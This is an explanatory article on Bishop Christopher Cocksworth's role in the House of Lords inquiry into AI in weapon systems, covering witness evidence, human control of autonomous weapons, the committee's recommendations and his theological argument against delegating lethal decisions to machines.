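# Bishop Christopher Cocksworth on the ethics of AI in weapon systems

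## Who is Christopher Cocksworth, and how did he come to examine AI weapons?

Christopher Cocksworth is a Church of England bishop and theologian who sat on the House of Lords committee that investigated artificial intelligence in weapon systems in 2023. He was Bishop of Coventry at the time and later became Dean of Windsor. His fullest statement on the subject is *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*, an essay in the Anglican magazine *The Living Church*. He argues there that humans must keep control of lethal decisions because responsibility for them cannot pass to a machine. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee also asked for human control, though more on legal and practical grounds than religious ones.

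Before becoming Bishop of Coventry in 2008, Cocksworth spent most of his career as a chaplain and a teacher of clergy. According to the government's press notice, *Appointment of Dean of Windsor* (2023), he studied at Manchester University, trained for ministry in Nottingham and became a priest in 1989. He went to Royal Holloway, University of London, as chaplain in 1992, directed a theological training scheme from 1997, and in 2001 became Principal of Ridley Hall, a Cambridge college that prepares people for ordination. This background did not make him an expert on weapons or computing. When he spoke after a former head of the armed forces in one evidence session, he described his own questions as "of a much more amateur sort".

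Coventry gave him a connection with war. German bombers destroyed the city's medieval cathedral in November 1940. Its clergy kept the ruins, which stand beside the cathedral that opened in 1962, and built a ministry of reconciliation around them, first with Germany and then with other places divided by conflict. Bishops of Coventry inherit that work, and people expect them to have something to say about war. But Cocksworth does not mention the bombing in his essay on AI, and he bases his argument on a doctrine about human beings rather than on the city's history.

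He could join a parliamentary inquiry because he was one of the 26 Church of England bishops who sit in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Medieval kings summoned bishops to Parliament as landholders and counsellors, and bishops have sat there ever since, apart from a gap in the seventeenth century. Five senior bishops sit by right. The other 21 seats go mostly by length of service, which is why Cocksworth waited four years for his. These Lords Spiritual belong to no party and give up their seats when they leave their dioceses. UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry* dates his membership from 19 November 2012 to 6 November 2023. The Gazette's *Crown Office* (2023) confirms that the King formally granted him the deanery of Windsor on the day his membership ended.

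### The committee

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, suggested the inquiry in 2022, when members of the House put forward 20 proposals for one-year committees. The Liaison Committee chose four, and explained the background to this one in the House of Lords' *New committee activity in 2023* (2022). The Ministry of Defence had published an AI strategy that June, together with an ethics statement under which any AI weapon that identifies and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners complained that the ministry had not explained how to determine what a given context required. The ministry also had no operative definition of such weapons, although a Lords committee had asked the government in 2018 to align its definition with those of other countries.

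The House appointed the new committee on 31 January 2023 "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems, and to make recommendations". The motion set a deadline of 30 November and gave the committee power to send for people and papers, appoint specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023). It named 13 members. Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer without a party) and former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired the committee. The other members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary; Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former Conservative defence minister; and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff. Cocksworth was the only bishop. He remembers a committee of 14, and its membership did change during the year. House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)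 lists three peers present at the 7 September session who were not on the January list.

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns on armed drones, objected that the members came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and military establishment". That fairly describes the best-known members. Cocksworth, a diocesan bishop with a seat in Parliament, was hardly an outsider, but he had no background in party politics or defence.

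The committee began taking evidence in March. It heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, by Drone Wars UK's count. During the inquiry, Lisvane wrote in PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare* about sources of evidence including AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, industry, and retired soldiers and civil servants. He also described plans to visit research establishments in Cambridge, Glasgow and Edinburgh. Two specialists, Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, advised the members. Cocksworth recalls the testimony as "fascinating and frightening at the same time".

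Cocksworth left the committee two and a half weeks before its inquiry closed. According to UK Parliament, his membership ended on 6 November, when he left the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond* shows that Houghton served until 23 November, the day the inquiry closed. The report was published on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems*. Cocksworth therefore served for nine of the inquiry's ten months, and he was present in September when the committee questioned the minister for defence procurement.

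The report's recommendations are best attributed to the committee, and to Cocksworth only where he has endorsed them in his own name. In the essay he endorses two of them, the demands that ethics be central to government policy and that there be human control at every stage of a weapon's life. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, the Bishop of Newcastle reasonably called him "a member of the committee producing the report" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement*, 2024). But a committee report is a collective text, and even a member who served to the end may not agree with every part of it. Hamilton admitted in the same debate that he was less supportive of the passages on international humanitarian law than "perhaps I should be, having signed up to the committee report" (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*,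 2024).

### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. There is no internationally agreed definition, but Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave the committee essentially this one on 30 March 2023, in a session recorded in House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used almost the same wording in evidence published by UK Parliament. Neither definition mentions AI, because autonomy depends on who or what picks the target after activation. The user of an ordinary guided missile chooses a particular tank in a particular place, whereas the user of an AWS, Boulanin explained, specifies a type of target, and the weapon strikes when its sensors find a match. The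 user may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

Lord Grocott, a Labour member, found the discussion too academic and asked for "something I can get my hands on". Boulanin gave the Phalanx and Harpy weapon systems as examples.

Phalanx is a gun system that defends a ship at close range. In its automatic mode it detects incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them, which is useful when an attack is too fast or too large for the crew to handle. The crew can also run it in a mode where a person authorises each use of force. Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told the committee that Phalanx causes relatively little controversy because it operates at sea, where there should be few civilians. Hamilton later said that most major Royal Navy ships carry it. This is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's assurance that the UK has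 no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The assurance can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something more than Boulanin's definition, and without an official definition nobody outside the ministry can tell what that is.

Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1990s, is closer to what worries people. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. Mobile air-defence radars are hard to hit because their crews switch them on only briefly, so an attacker often does not know where they are. The operator sends Harpy to circle over an area and destroy any radar it detects. Munitions of this type were at first "fire and forget", meaning nobody could steer or recall them after launch. Manufacturers later added remote control so that an operator could abort the mission. Boulanin took this as a sign that armed forces do not always want more autonomy.

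Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) have been in service for decades. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces have generally used them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening.

Military people often describe the human role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" fires by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx can work either way. An early fire-and-forget munition had nobody in either position once it was in the air. Boulanin still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, because the supervisor can intervene but does not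 have to. Lisvane wrote in his PoliticsHome article that having a human in the loop gives the law an identifiable decision-maker but rules out full automation, which some states may not want to give up.

Having a person at a console does not guarantee much control over a weapon, however. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and an operator with three seconds to respond to a flashing box on a screen may approve everything. This concern led to the phrase "meaningful human control", which Boulanin traced to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. It means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon for its use of force to be truly their decision. Some of those involved in the international talks dislike the word "control", he said, because it might imply a hand on the weapon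 at every moment. The UK government's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", avoids that implication by letting the degree of involvement vary with the weapon and the setting. This is sensible because a ship's gun in open water and a drone over a town do not need the same supervision, but the standard is hard to fail because it states no minimum level of involvement.

Commanders can exercise control before an attack as well as during it. They can restrict the types of target, the area and the time, and they can put up fences and issue warnings to keep civilians away. Boulanin gave the example of limiting a munition to loitering for ten minutes instead of three hours. Limits that people set in advance and a machine then follows are prior control, and much of the disagreement about AWS is over whether prior control can be enough.

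International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, adds tests that any attack must meet. The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Harpy shows why the second rule is harder for a machine. A signal from an air-defence radar is decent evidence that the target is military, but the signal is the same whether the radar stands in a desert or beside a block of flats, so somebody has to know the surroundings to judge proportionality. Boulanin made the legal version of this point in reply to a question from Cocksworth. He said that complying with the law is something people and states do, not weapons, and that, on a reading that many legal advisers share, humans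 must ultimately make the judgments that distinction and proportionality demand.

### Where his views are on record

The essay deserves the most weight because Cocksworth wrote it under his own name after the inquiry had ended, and he explains in it what he believes and why. It is short and written for church readers, so he leaves practical questions open. He concedes that what human control means for each weapon "is a complex matter in practice". He also recalls that the committee's work reinforced the moral position he had brought to it, though recollections of this kind tend to simplify how a person's views developed.

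Cocksworth's speeches on war in the House of Lords are also his own statements, and they are good evidence of how he reasons about the use of force. Applying that reasoning to autonomous weapons is an inference unless he makes the link himself. The Bishop of Newcastle's speech of April 2024 should not count as his. She appealed to just war principles while he was present, but on his behalf she said only that he would be delighted by the attention to the report.

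The questions he put to witnesses are much weaker evidence of what he believed. A committee member may ask about a problem because it worries him, because the witness knows about it, or because the committee needs an answer in the transcript. On 30 March Cocksworth asked how a commander could judge the right level of human involvement in a weapon that changes as the battle changes, and he hedged with "if I understand it correctly" and "I may be mistaken". He plainly found the problem difficult, but this doesn't show that he thought it insoluble. Where a question anticipates something in the essay, it shows that he had already raised the concern in 2023 and did not read it back into the inquiry afterwards.

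## What did he ask in the inquiry, and what did the committee recommend?

Most of Cocksworth's questions were about the people involved with AI weapons. He asked whether operators would trust a weapon too much, how a commander could answer for a machine that changes, and who would make sure that officials and engineers followed their ethical principles. Witnesses answered some of these questions well, but on others even the Ministry of Defence had to say that it would come back to him.

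### Automation bias and speed

Cocksworth chaired the session on 25 May 2023 in Lisvane's absence, which gave him the most room to pursue his own interests. According to the House of Lords transcript, he opened with automation bias, using his satnav as an example. He said he sometimes obeys it even though he suspects it is wrong, and at other times decides it is always wrong and ignores it, which he admitted was "not helpful either". He asked whether this was a big concern with AI weapons and what could be done about it.

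Gopal Ramchurn, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Southampton, said that people who work with automated tools for a long time become complacent. A tired drone pilot lets the machine handle low-risk decisions and is then unprepared when a high-risk one arrives. He also thought it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that act in a fraction of a second. He said it is hard to ask for meaningful human control in that situation.

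Kenneth Payne of King's College London had recommended training as a remedy in April. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies human-machine teams at the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, preferred to address the problem through the machine's design. He said the machine should alert its operator when it is uncertain or encounters something absent from its training data, so that the operator gradually learns when to step in. This works only if the machine can detect those cases, since otherwise it would make confident mistakes without alerting anyone. Ramchurn warned that such systems may not recognise the situation they are in.

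Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over its work on the US military's Project Maven, was even more pessimistic on 29 June. She told the committee that supervising a machine that is nearly always right is very boring, and that people do it badly. According to the House of Lords transcript, she said she had put a bug into her own code the week before by accepting a bad change that ChatGPT suggested. If someone who knows the research makes that mistake at her desk, training will probably not stop a soldier from making it under fire. Nolan wanted people to stay actively involved in the task instead of watching over it.

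That takes time, which an operator may not have. Cocksworth asked van Diggelen, "How do we retain any meaningful human control at speed?" Van Diggelen's answer was prior control, which moves the human decision to the planning stage, when there is time to think through what might happen.

Suppose an officer has to protect a fuel depot from small drones overnight. At six in the evening she tells a gun system to fire only at uncrewed aircraft within two kilometres, only between ten and four, and only when no crewed aircraft is nearby. If it cannot classify an object, it must hold fire and call her. At two in the morning a drone dives at the depot and the gun destroys it within a second. Nobody had time to approve the shot, but it was still the officer's decision, because this was the attack she had in mind. An hour later a drone carrying blood to a hospital strays into range. This drone also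 meets every condition she set, so the gun destroys it.

Prior control is therefore limited by the officer's foresight. Van Diggelen accepted that whoever gives the instructions must anticipate both how events may unfold and how the machine will behave, and he noted that an enemy will try to be unpredictable. Lord Browne objected that the committee had repeatedly heard evidence that algorithms can behave differently in apparently identical circumstances. Van Diggelen replied that armed forces should test each system for well-defined tasks and not use one that is very unpredictable to humans. This rule is sensible, but it gives up some of AI's appeal in a weapon, because he had also said that AI, unlike older technology, can cope with the unforeseen.

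Cocksworth had also asked about speed on 11 May, when he joined from Kenya to question Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London. According to the House of Lords transcript, he asked how to reduce the risk that fast systems would escalate a conflict. Freedman worried about leaders making big decisions under pressure on false information, perhaps planted by an enemy. He added that new technology generally leaves commanders better informed, though a mistake by a trusted system can do more damage. Cocksworth found this "in many ways reassuring". Payne's evidence was less reassuring. He had described a war game by the RAND research organisation in which neither side knew how much the other had handed over to machines, so each had reason to strike first and the conflict escalated rapidly.

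Cocksworth then asked Freedman whether general intelligence was closer than people had assumed, citing Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just issued a public warning about the technology. Freedman wanted to teach people what the tools can and cannot do, and suggested that limits on computing capacity might slow progress, though they have not done so yet. He also joked that ChatGPT might write sermons, and Cocksworth replied that he had banned it.

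### Weapons that adapt or learn

Prior control rests on the assumption that a weapon, once launched, is still the one the commander understood beforehand. On 30 March, Cocksworth challenged that assumption by asking about weapons that change in battle. He added that the commander might lack the technical expertise to judge.

In his reply, recorded in the House of Lords transcript, Boulanin distinguished weapons that adapt from weapons that keep learning. A weapon may respond differently in bad weather, or when civilians appear, because its designers programmed it to. That can be acceptable, since people can still predict what it will do. A weapon that keeps learning changes its own parameters, so it may no longer be the weapon that lawyers approved. States bound by the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This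 check is called an Article 36 review. Boulanin said that a weapon that kept learning would need a new review, and that some people would call it inherently unlawful. He could accept one that gathered data during a mission if engineers retested it before it flew again.

The distinction is useful to a commander, though Charles Ovink of the UN pointed out that adaptation also makes a weapon less predictable. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it, and an enemy would deliberately cause similar errors in a weapon.

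Cocksworth returned to the subject on 7 September, when he asked James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, and two senior colleagues how the ministry trained people to work with weapons that learn in deployment. Cartlidge talked about Phalanx, which a commander has to switch on. Cocksworth replied that the human role there looked straightforward and that he was thinking of systems that AI made far more complex. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, said that if a machine learned to do something substantially different, it would have to go back through an Article 36 review.

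Cocksworth asked what he called an "ignorant sort of question": how long does a review take? Nobody gave him a definite time. In the House of Lords transcript, Lincoln says it depends on the system, and Cartlidge adds that an urgent review can be very quick and a complex one far longer. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, of UK Strategic Command, said the ministry was looking at ways to assess a learning weapon in the field but was "probably not there yet". The length of a review matters because a learning weapon could change in hours. If the review takes months, the armed forces must stop the weapon learning, withdraw it, or use a version that nobody has checked.

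On 30 March Cocksworth had also asked whether Parliament should prepare for weapons that the ministry described as "a long way off". Ovink thought the technology to select and attack a target without a person already existed, and that the open questions were about law and reliability. The ministry sounded calmer because its witnesses defined full autonomy narrowly, as they explained in the September session. Cartlidge said Phalanx was not fully autonomous because a human decides to turn it on, and Lincoln said a fully autonomous weapon would be one with no human accountability. Lord Fairfax asked about a swarm of defensive drones that choose their own targets once a person has released them. Cartlidge thought they would arguably be lawful if their designers had set tight limits. On this reading, hardly any weapon that a person launches could count as fully autonomous, so the promise not to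 possess fully autonomous weapons rules out very little.

### Who keeps the ethics?

A Ministry of Defence policy statement had suggested that private companies act as a moral check on the armed forces, because they will refuse work they disapprove of. On 20 April Cocksworth asked four witnesses whether they agreed. He also mentioned a suggestion in evidence to the committee that technologists should take a "digital Hippocratic oath".

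None of them took up the oath. Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then working for Fujitsu, said the ministry should look at several centuries of corporate history, starting with the East India Company. He said that companies care about ethics when their customers do, and that it would be unwise to outsource morality to them. Cocksworth answered that he did not mean relying on companies, and asked whether they still had a part to play. Payne sided with Dear and recalled that Google had set up an ethics board and soon shut it down. Courtney Bowman of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, agreed that companies should not be society's conscience. But according to the House of Lords transcript, he insisted that some "mission-oriented" firms build responsibility into their work, a claim he had an obvious interest in making.

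The evidence on 29 June supported both sides. Nolan's resignation shows that employees sometimes refuse. But Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quoted an industry figure who said that restrictions on a weapon were "a client decision". At least one supplier was therefore leaving to its customers the moral check that the ministry was looking to companies to provide.

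In September, Cocksworth asked the ministry how it put its ethical principles into practice. Cartlidge spoke with feeling about Ukraine and the duty to defend people. Cocksworth said that this was not quite his point and asked again. Lincoln then described a rulebook in preparation that would require developers to analyse the hazards of an AI system and show that they had built the principles in. Cocksworth suggested that the ministry's ethics panel, which had met five times since March 2021, might check whether this was working, and Lincoln replied, "I am sure we can reflect on that."

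He had also looked for firmer rules at the UN. In spring 2023 the UK joined the United States and others in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons, and on 29 June he asked whether these came close to the principles the witnesses wanted. Christian Enemark, professor of international relations at Southampton, said they were only an interpretation of existing law. Nolan thought they were too demanding for commanders, who would have to predict the damage from an attack without choosing its exact target, time or place. Yusef said guidelines not backed by a treaty depend on trust, to which Cocksworth replied, "So you need something weightier."

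Later in the session Lord Houghton asked the witnesses to accept "proceed with caution" as a policy. He would not bring into service any weapon whose autonomous behaviour people could not understand or predict, and would keep meaningful human control over the rest. He suggested that machines might one day judge distinction and proportionality if the technology proved capable. Enemark replied that this was impossible because only humans can make such judgments. Cocksworth interrupted to ask whether Enemark meant impossible "a priori", on philosophical grounds, whatever the technology could do.

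The chair turned to another witness and the question went unanswered. A few minutes later, Nolan raised a more practical objection. She said a weapon in the field cannot judge proportionality because it does not know the wider strategy that gives an attack its value. A commander could perhaps supply that value before launch, but it may change while the weapon is in the air. Better communications might therefore weaken Nolan's objection, but Enemark's would stand however good the machines became. The difference hardly matters for present policy, since Houghton also wanted a human in control until someone had proved that a machine could do the job.

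### What the committee recommended

Houghton's phrase became the title of the committee's report. The members wanted the government to put ethics at the centre of its policy and to ensure human control at all stages of an AWS's life, including while the weapon is in use. Cocksworth endorses both demands in The Living Church. Lincoln and Cartlidge had also spoken of the whole life cycle, but in their account careful programming and a decision to switch the weapon on could be enough.

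The committee also recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems. Cartlidge had resisted this in September, saying a rigid definition could have unintended consequences, although he read out the American definition and called it helpful. The committee thought it was possible to write a definition that would last.

The committee wanted Britain to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Ovink had warned in March that faster analysis may leave leaders less time to decide and make misunderstandings between nuclear states more likely.

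The committee's last major demand was public and parliamentary endorsement. Browne had complained in May that nobody had consulted the public about autonomous weapons. When members asked Cartlidge how he knew what people would accept, he pointed to general elections and said he did not know what the polls showed. Lisvane did not accept that an election result authorises every policy that follows. Church in Parliament records that the Bishop of Newcastle also stressed public confidence when the Lords debated the report.

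### The government's response and the debate

The government replied in February 2024. It declined to adopt a definition and maintained that international humanitarian law was the right way to regulate these weapons. It also repeated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons. That commitment is weaker than what the committee had asked for, because AI could still shape the warnings and options on which a prime minister based the final decision.

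In the Lords debate that April, Houghton and Hamilton warned against too much caution, as both had during the inquiry. Houghton had told Cartlidge in September that the greatest benefits of AI might come from its riskiest uses, and that many opponents would not observe the same limits. Hamilton had feared that bad publicity could lead Britain to reject the technology and then face an enemy who had it. His doubts about the legal passages were not new either, as he had said in May 2023 that states sign up to international humanitarian law because it is "largely meaningless".

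Enemark had given Houghton the best reply in June, when he said that caution can itself be a military advantage if it prevents an army from killing its own soldiers or starting a fight at machine speed that it cannot stop. The risk of falling behind remains, but weapons that commanders cannot trust would do little to reduce it.

### Britain and the UN talks since then

In November 2024 the ministry published the rulebook that Lincoln had described. Labour, by then in office, kept the policy's main points: no fully autonomous weapons, human involvement that varies with the context, and no new treaty. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for the armed forces to adopt AI and autonomous systems faster.

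Browne had pressed Cartlidge in September 2023 on the international talks held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He said that more than 90 countries favoured a binding agreement and the UN Secretary-General wanted one by 2026, but the talks run by consensus and Russia was using that rule as a veto. Cartlidge still thought the forum effective. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York, where no single state has a veto. These took place in May 2025. The Geneva group kept working on the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and the Secretary-General's deadline is close.

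## Why does he think a machine should not decide to kill?

Cocksworth thinks that killing requires a kind of judgment machines lack, and that people bear a responsibility for it which they must not pass on. He draws both reasons from the doctrine of the image of God, the belief from Genesis 1:26 that God made human beings in his own likeness and so gave them a distinctive dignity and calling.

His essay in The Living Church is undated, but he almost certainly wrote it in 2024. It discusses the committee's report of December 2023, and the magazine's author page, The Living Church's *Christopher Cocksworth*, lists it below his article on the House of Commons vote on assisted dying in late November 2024. He also says that a study by the theologian Nicole Kunkel will appear "next year". Kunkel's *An Ethical Evaluation of Lethal Functions in Autoregulative Weapons Systems* (2024) came out on 30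 December 2024, two days before 2025, the year he probably meant. He could also have written the essay in December 2023, after the committee's report came out, but the dates only just allow it.

### The argument step by step

Cocksworth was writing for church readers and did not number his premises. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. God made human beings in his image, so they can reason and, at their best, judge wisely.
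2. What people call machine intelligence is computation, which differs in kind from human intelligence.
3. A decision to kill needs judgment that sees the whole situation, is free to depart from its programming and can show mercy.
4. Computation cannot supply that judgment.
5. Someone must answer for a lethal decision, before the law and before God, and this is a human calling.
6. To pass the calling to something that is not human is, in his words, "a denial of humanity", and it will deform the people who do it.

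He concludes that meaningful human control of weapons is essential.

Cocksworth's argument depends heavily on his description of judgment, but he gives no example of it in war. George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War is a good one. He had an enemy soldier in his sights who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not fire, because he had come to shoot at Fascists and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The soldier was a lawful target, and no rule required Orwell to spare him. An engineer could program a weapon to ignore half-dressed men, but that would only remove them from its list of targets. Mercy means sparing someone your instructions allow you to kill, which is presumably why Cocksworth mentions it alongside the freedom "to do otherwise".

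### Computation and idolatry

Cocksworth writes in The Living Church that projecting human features onto machines is "only one step away from idolatry". He dislikes the word "intelligence" for machines enough to end the essay with it in quotation marks. An idol is an object that people make and then treat as something more. The book of Isaiah mocks a man who burns half a log to cook his dinner and prays to the other half. Cocksworth does not cite the passage, but it fits his worry that people will build a weapon and then credit it with the competence to decide who lives. He does not call the use of AI idolatrous, and he found much of the military AI he learned about uncontroversial.

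Two witnesses had made the practical part of this point without appealing to theology. Yasmin Afina of Chatham House told the committee on 30 March 2023 that the word "intelligence" borrows from a human trait, and she listed misleading assumptions about AI among its risks. In the same session, Boulanin warned Cocksworth against anthropomorphising autonomous weapons, according to the House of Lords transcript. An officer who thinks of a weapon as complying with the law may forget that he is the one who must comply.

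But a better name is no guide to how well the machine works. A chess program only computes, yet it beats every human player. To show that computation is the wrong thing to rely on in war, Cocksworth has to explain what it leaves out.

### Reckoning and judgment

He takes that account from Kunkel, who draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme as his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. It covers both older AI, which followed rules written by programmers, and newer AI, which learns patterns from data. The University of Toronto, where Smith taught, summarises his idea of judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

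Suppose a weapon's software labels a signal "enemy radar" with 97% confidence. Reckoning can produce the label and the percentage. Someone with judgment also understands that the label refers to a real object, cares whether it is true, and will abandon it if the evidence shows it is wrong. A wrong label is a false entry in the software, and a person with judgment knows that somebody may have died because of it.

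Smith gives Cocksworth less support than the essay implies. Smith argues that the machines people have or are likely to build are nowhere near genuine intelligence. Cocksworth says that God enables human beings to judge, so in his view it seems engineers could not give a machine that ability. Smith also describes judgment as dispassionate, whereas Cocksworth includes empathy and mercy, which a machine might conceivably lack even if it could judge in Smith's sense.

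*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), an essay in the journal *Ethics and International Affairs*, makes the more damaging criticism that Smith's notion of judgment is highly idealised and settles less than he suggests about when people should use AI. The problem is easy to see in war. James Black of RAND Europe reminded the committee that soldiers get tired, angry and traumatised, and that a few commit war crimes. A soldier who is free to spare a man, as Orwell did, is also free to shoot a prisoner. Cocksworth does say that human judgments show wisdom "at their best", but the soldiers a weapon will replace are not always at their best.

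The same essay points out that people worried about calculation displacing judgment long before AI. An officer who consults a table of permissible civilian deaths and approves every strike below the limit is also calculating rather than judging. This helps Cocksworth's case in one respect, because it means that keeping a human in charge is worthwhile only if the human actually judges.

Kunkel, who was a researcher in ethics at the theology faculty of Berlin's Humboldt University when her book appeared, avoids even the word "autonomy", which she finds too human, and prefers "autoregulation". A thermostat regulates itself in this sense without choosing the temperature. She writes as a contingent pacifist, someone who opposes war because of what it is actually like but does not hold that it could never be justified. She argues that these weapons will probably increase the risk to people not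 taking part in the fighting, and that a system of humans and machines can operate responsibly only if a human is in control.

She then turns to Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor whom the Nazis executed in 1945 for his part in the resistance. Bonhoeffer held that a responsible person must sometimes act in a way that incurs guilt, and must accept that guilt rather than look for a way to stay innocent. On Kunkel's reading, a weapon that regulates itself offers such a way out, and taking it makes a person guilty. Cocksworth does not mention Bonhoeffer or adopt her pacifism, but his charge that people would "evade" their calling is very close to hers, and Bonhoeffer helps to explain it. A soldier who lets a machine decide may feel that he has not killed anyone, but Kunkel and Cocksworth would both say that he is deceiving himself.

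### What AI can do in late 2026

Cocksworth does not distinguish the claim that machines lack the capacity to judge from the claim that people may not give away their responsibility. The distinction matters because progress in AI is relevant mainly to the first claim.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If Cocksworth meant that machines cannot do original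 reasoning of the highest difficulty, he would now be wrong. His remark that machine intelligence is "not intelligence as we know it" may still be true, but it no longer gives much reason to expect machines to fail at hard problems.

A proof is close to an ideal task for reckoning, however. The question is fixed, a computer can check the answer, and failed attempts hurt nobody. A commander who must decide whether destroying a fuel store is worth the lives of the family next door has none of these advantages. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is roughly the gap one would expect from Smith's distinction. But the gap could narrow, and much of targeting is already verifiable. For example, there is a right answer to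 whether an object is a tank, and a machine may well become better than a tired gunner at finding it.

Empathy is harder to test. Kenneth Payne told the committee in April 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had passed psychological tests of whether it could work out what another person falsely believes, at about the level of a ten-year-old. This ability is part of empathy and would help an army deceive its enemy, but a torturer has it too. Cocksworth uses the word to mean being moved by another person, which a test of prediction cannot detect.

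The unpredictability that worried the committee does not show that a machine has the freedom he describes. A weapon that behaves differently in two runs of the same test is defective, and if it spared someone in the second run, nobody would call that mercy. The comparison also raises a problem for Cocksworth, because many philosophers doubt that human beings have the power to do otherwise in any deep sense. He treats this power as a gift of God and does not argue that we have it.

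The claim about responsibility holds however capable machines become. A hypothetical governor must sign or refuse every death warrant in his state. A company sells him software that has studied his past decisions and would make the same ones, with fewer mistakes. He installs it and stops reviewing the warrants. Even if every decision matches the one he would have made, he has abandoned his duty, because the condemned were entitled to have him decide. Better software would only make it more tempting to hand over the decision. This is the stronger half of Cocksworth's case, but it still needs an answer to the objection that keeping the duty may result in more deaths.

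### If machines make fewer mistakes

Keith Dear, the former intelligence officer, put that objection to the committee on 20 April 2023. He proposed measuring how often people make errors in a simulator, then testing machines on the same scenarios. According to the House of Lords transcript, he said that if machines hit fewer wrong targets and missed fewer right ones, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority" to them. He imagined grieving parents suing the Ministry of Defence for leaving the decision to a human. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* credits the most compelling version of this argument to a 2009 book by the roboticist Ronald Arkin.

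An example with invented numbers shows its force. Suppose 900 civilians and 100 attackers approach a guard post at night. Soldiers alone wrongly shoot 2% of the civilians and fail to stop 10% of the attackers. A machine alone wrongly shoots 1% of the civilians and fails to stop 5% of the attackers. Each attacker who gets through kills two soldiers. A third arrangement allows firing only when the soldier and the machine agree. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

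| Who decides (invented figures) | Civilians shot | Attackers missed | Civilians and soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier alone | 18 | 10 | 38 |
| Machine alone | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| Both must agree | 0.2 | 14.5 | about 29 |

If the soldier alone is in charge, 19 more people die than if the machine is. Anyone who insists on this for the sake of human dignity has to explain those deaths to the families.

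Cocksworth could reply that the test may not resemble the war. For example, 20 of the 900 civilians in the simulator might carry irrigation pipes, which look like rocket launchers, and these 20 might account for eight of the machine's nine wrongful shootings. If the army then sent the machine to a farming valley where 200 of every 900 civilians carry pipes, it would wrongly shoot about 81 of every 900. That is more than four times the 18 shot by soldiers who still err at 2%, even though the machine scored better in the test. Ovink had made the general point in March, saying that differences between testing and deployment can produce outcomes nobody predicted.

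He could also reply that some decisions have no error rate because there is no known correct answer to test them against. Testers can count civilians wrongly shot only if they know who was a civilian, and no simulator contains the correct number of bystander deaths to accept for destroying a fuel store. Dear thought that testers could measure how well a machine meets the rule of proportionality. Payne was more doubtful, because the law itself contains a tension between everyone's right to life and the weighing of deaths against one another, and "we often fudge the issue". Bowman feared that machines would shift attention from how people reach a decision to its numerical results.

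Requiring the soldier and the machine to agree nearly eliminates the shooting of civilians, but more attackers get through, and ten more people die than with the machine alone. This rule also depends on the soldier thinking independently. If automation bias leads him to approve whatever the machine suggests, the results will be the same as when the machine decides alone, even though a soldier formally makes the decision.

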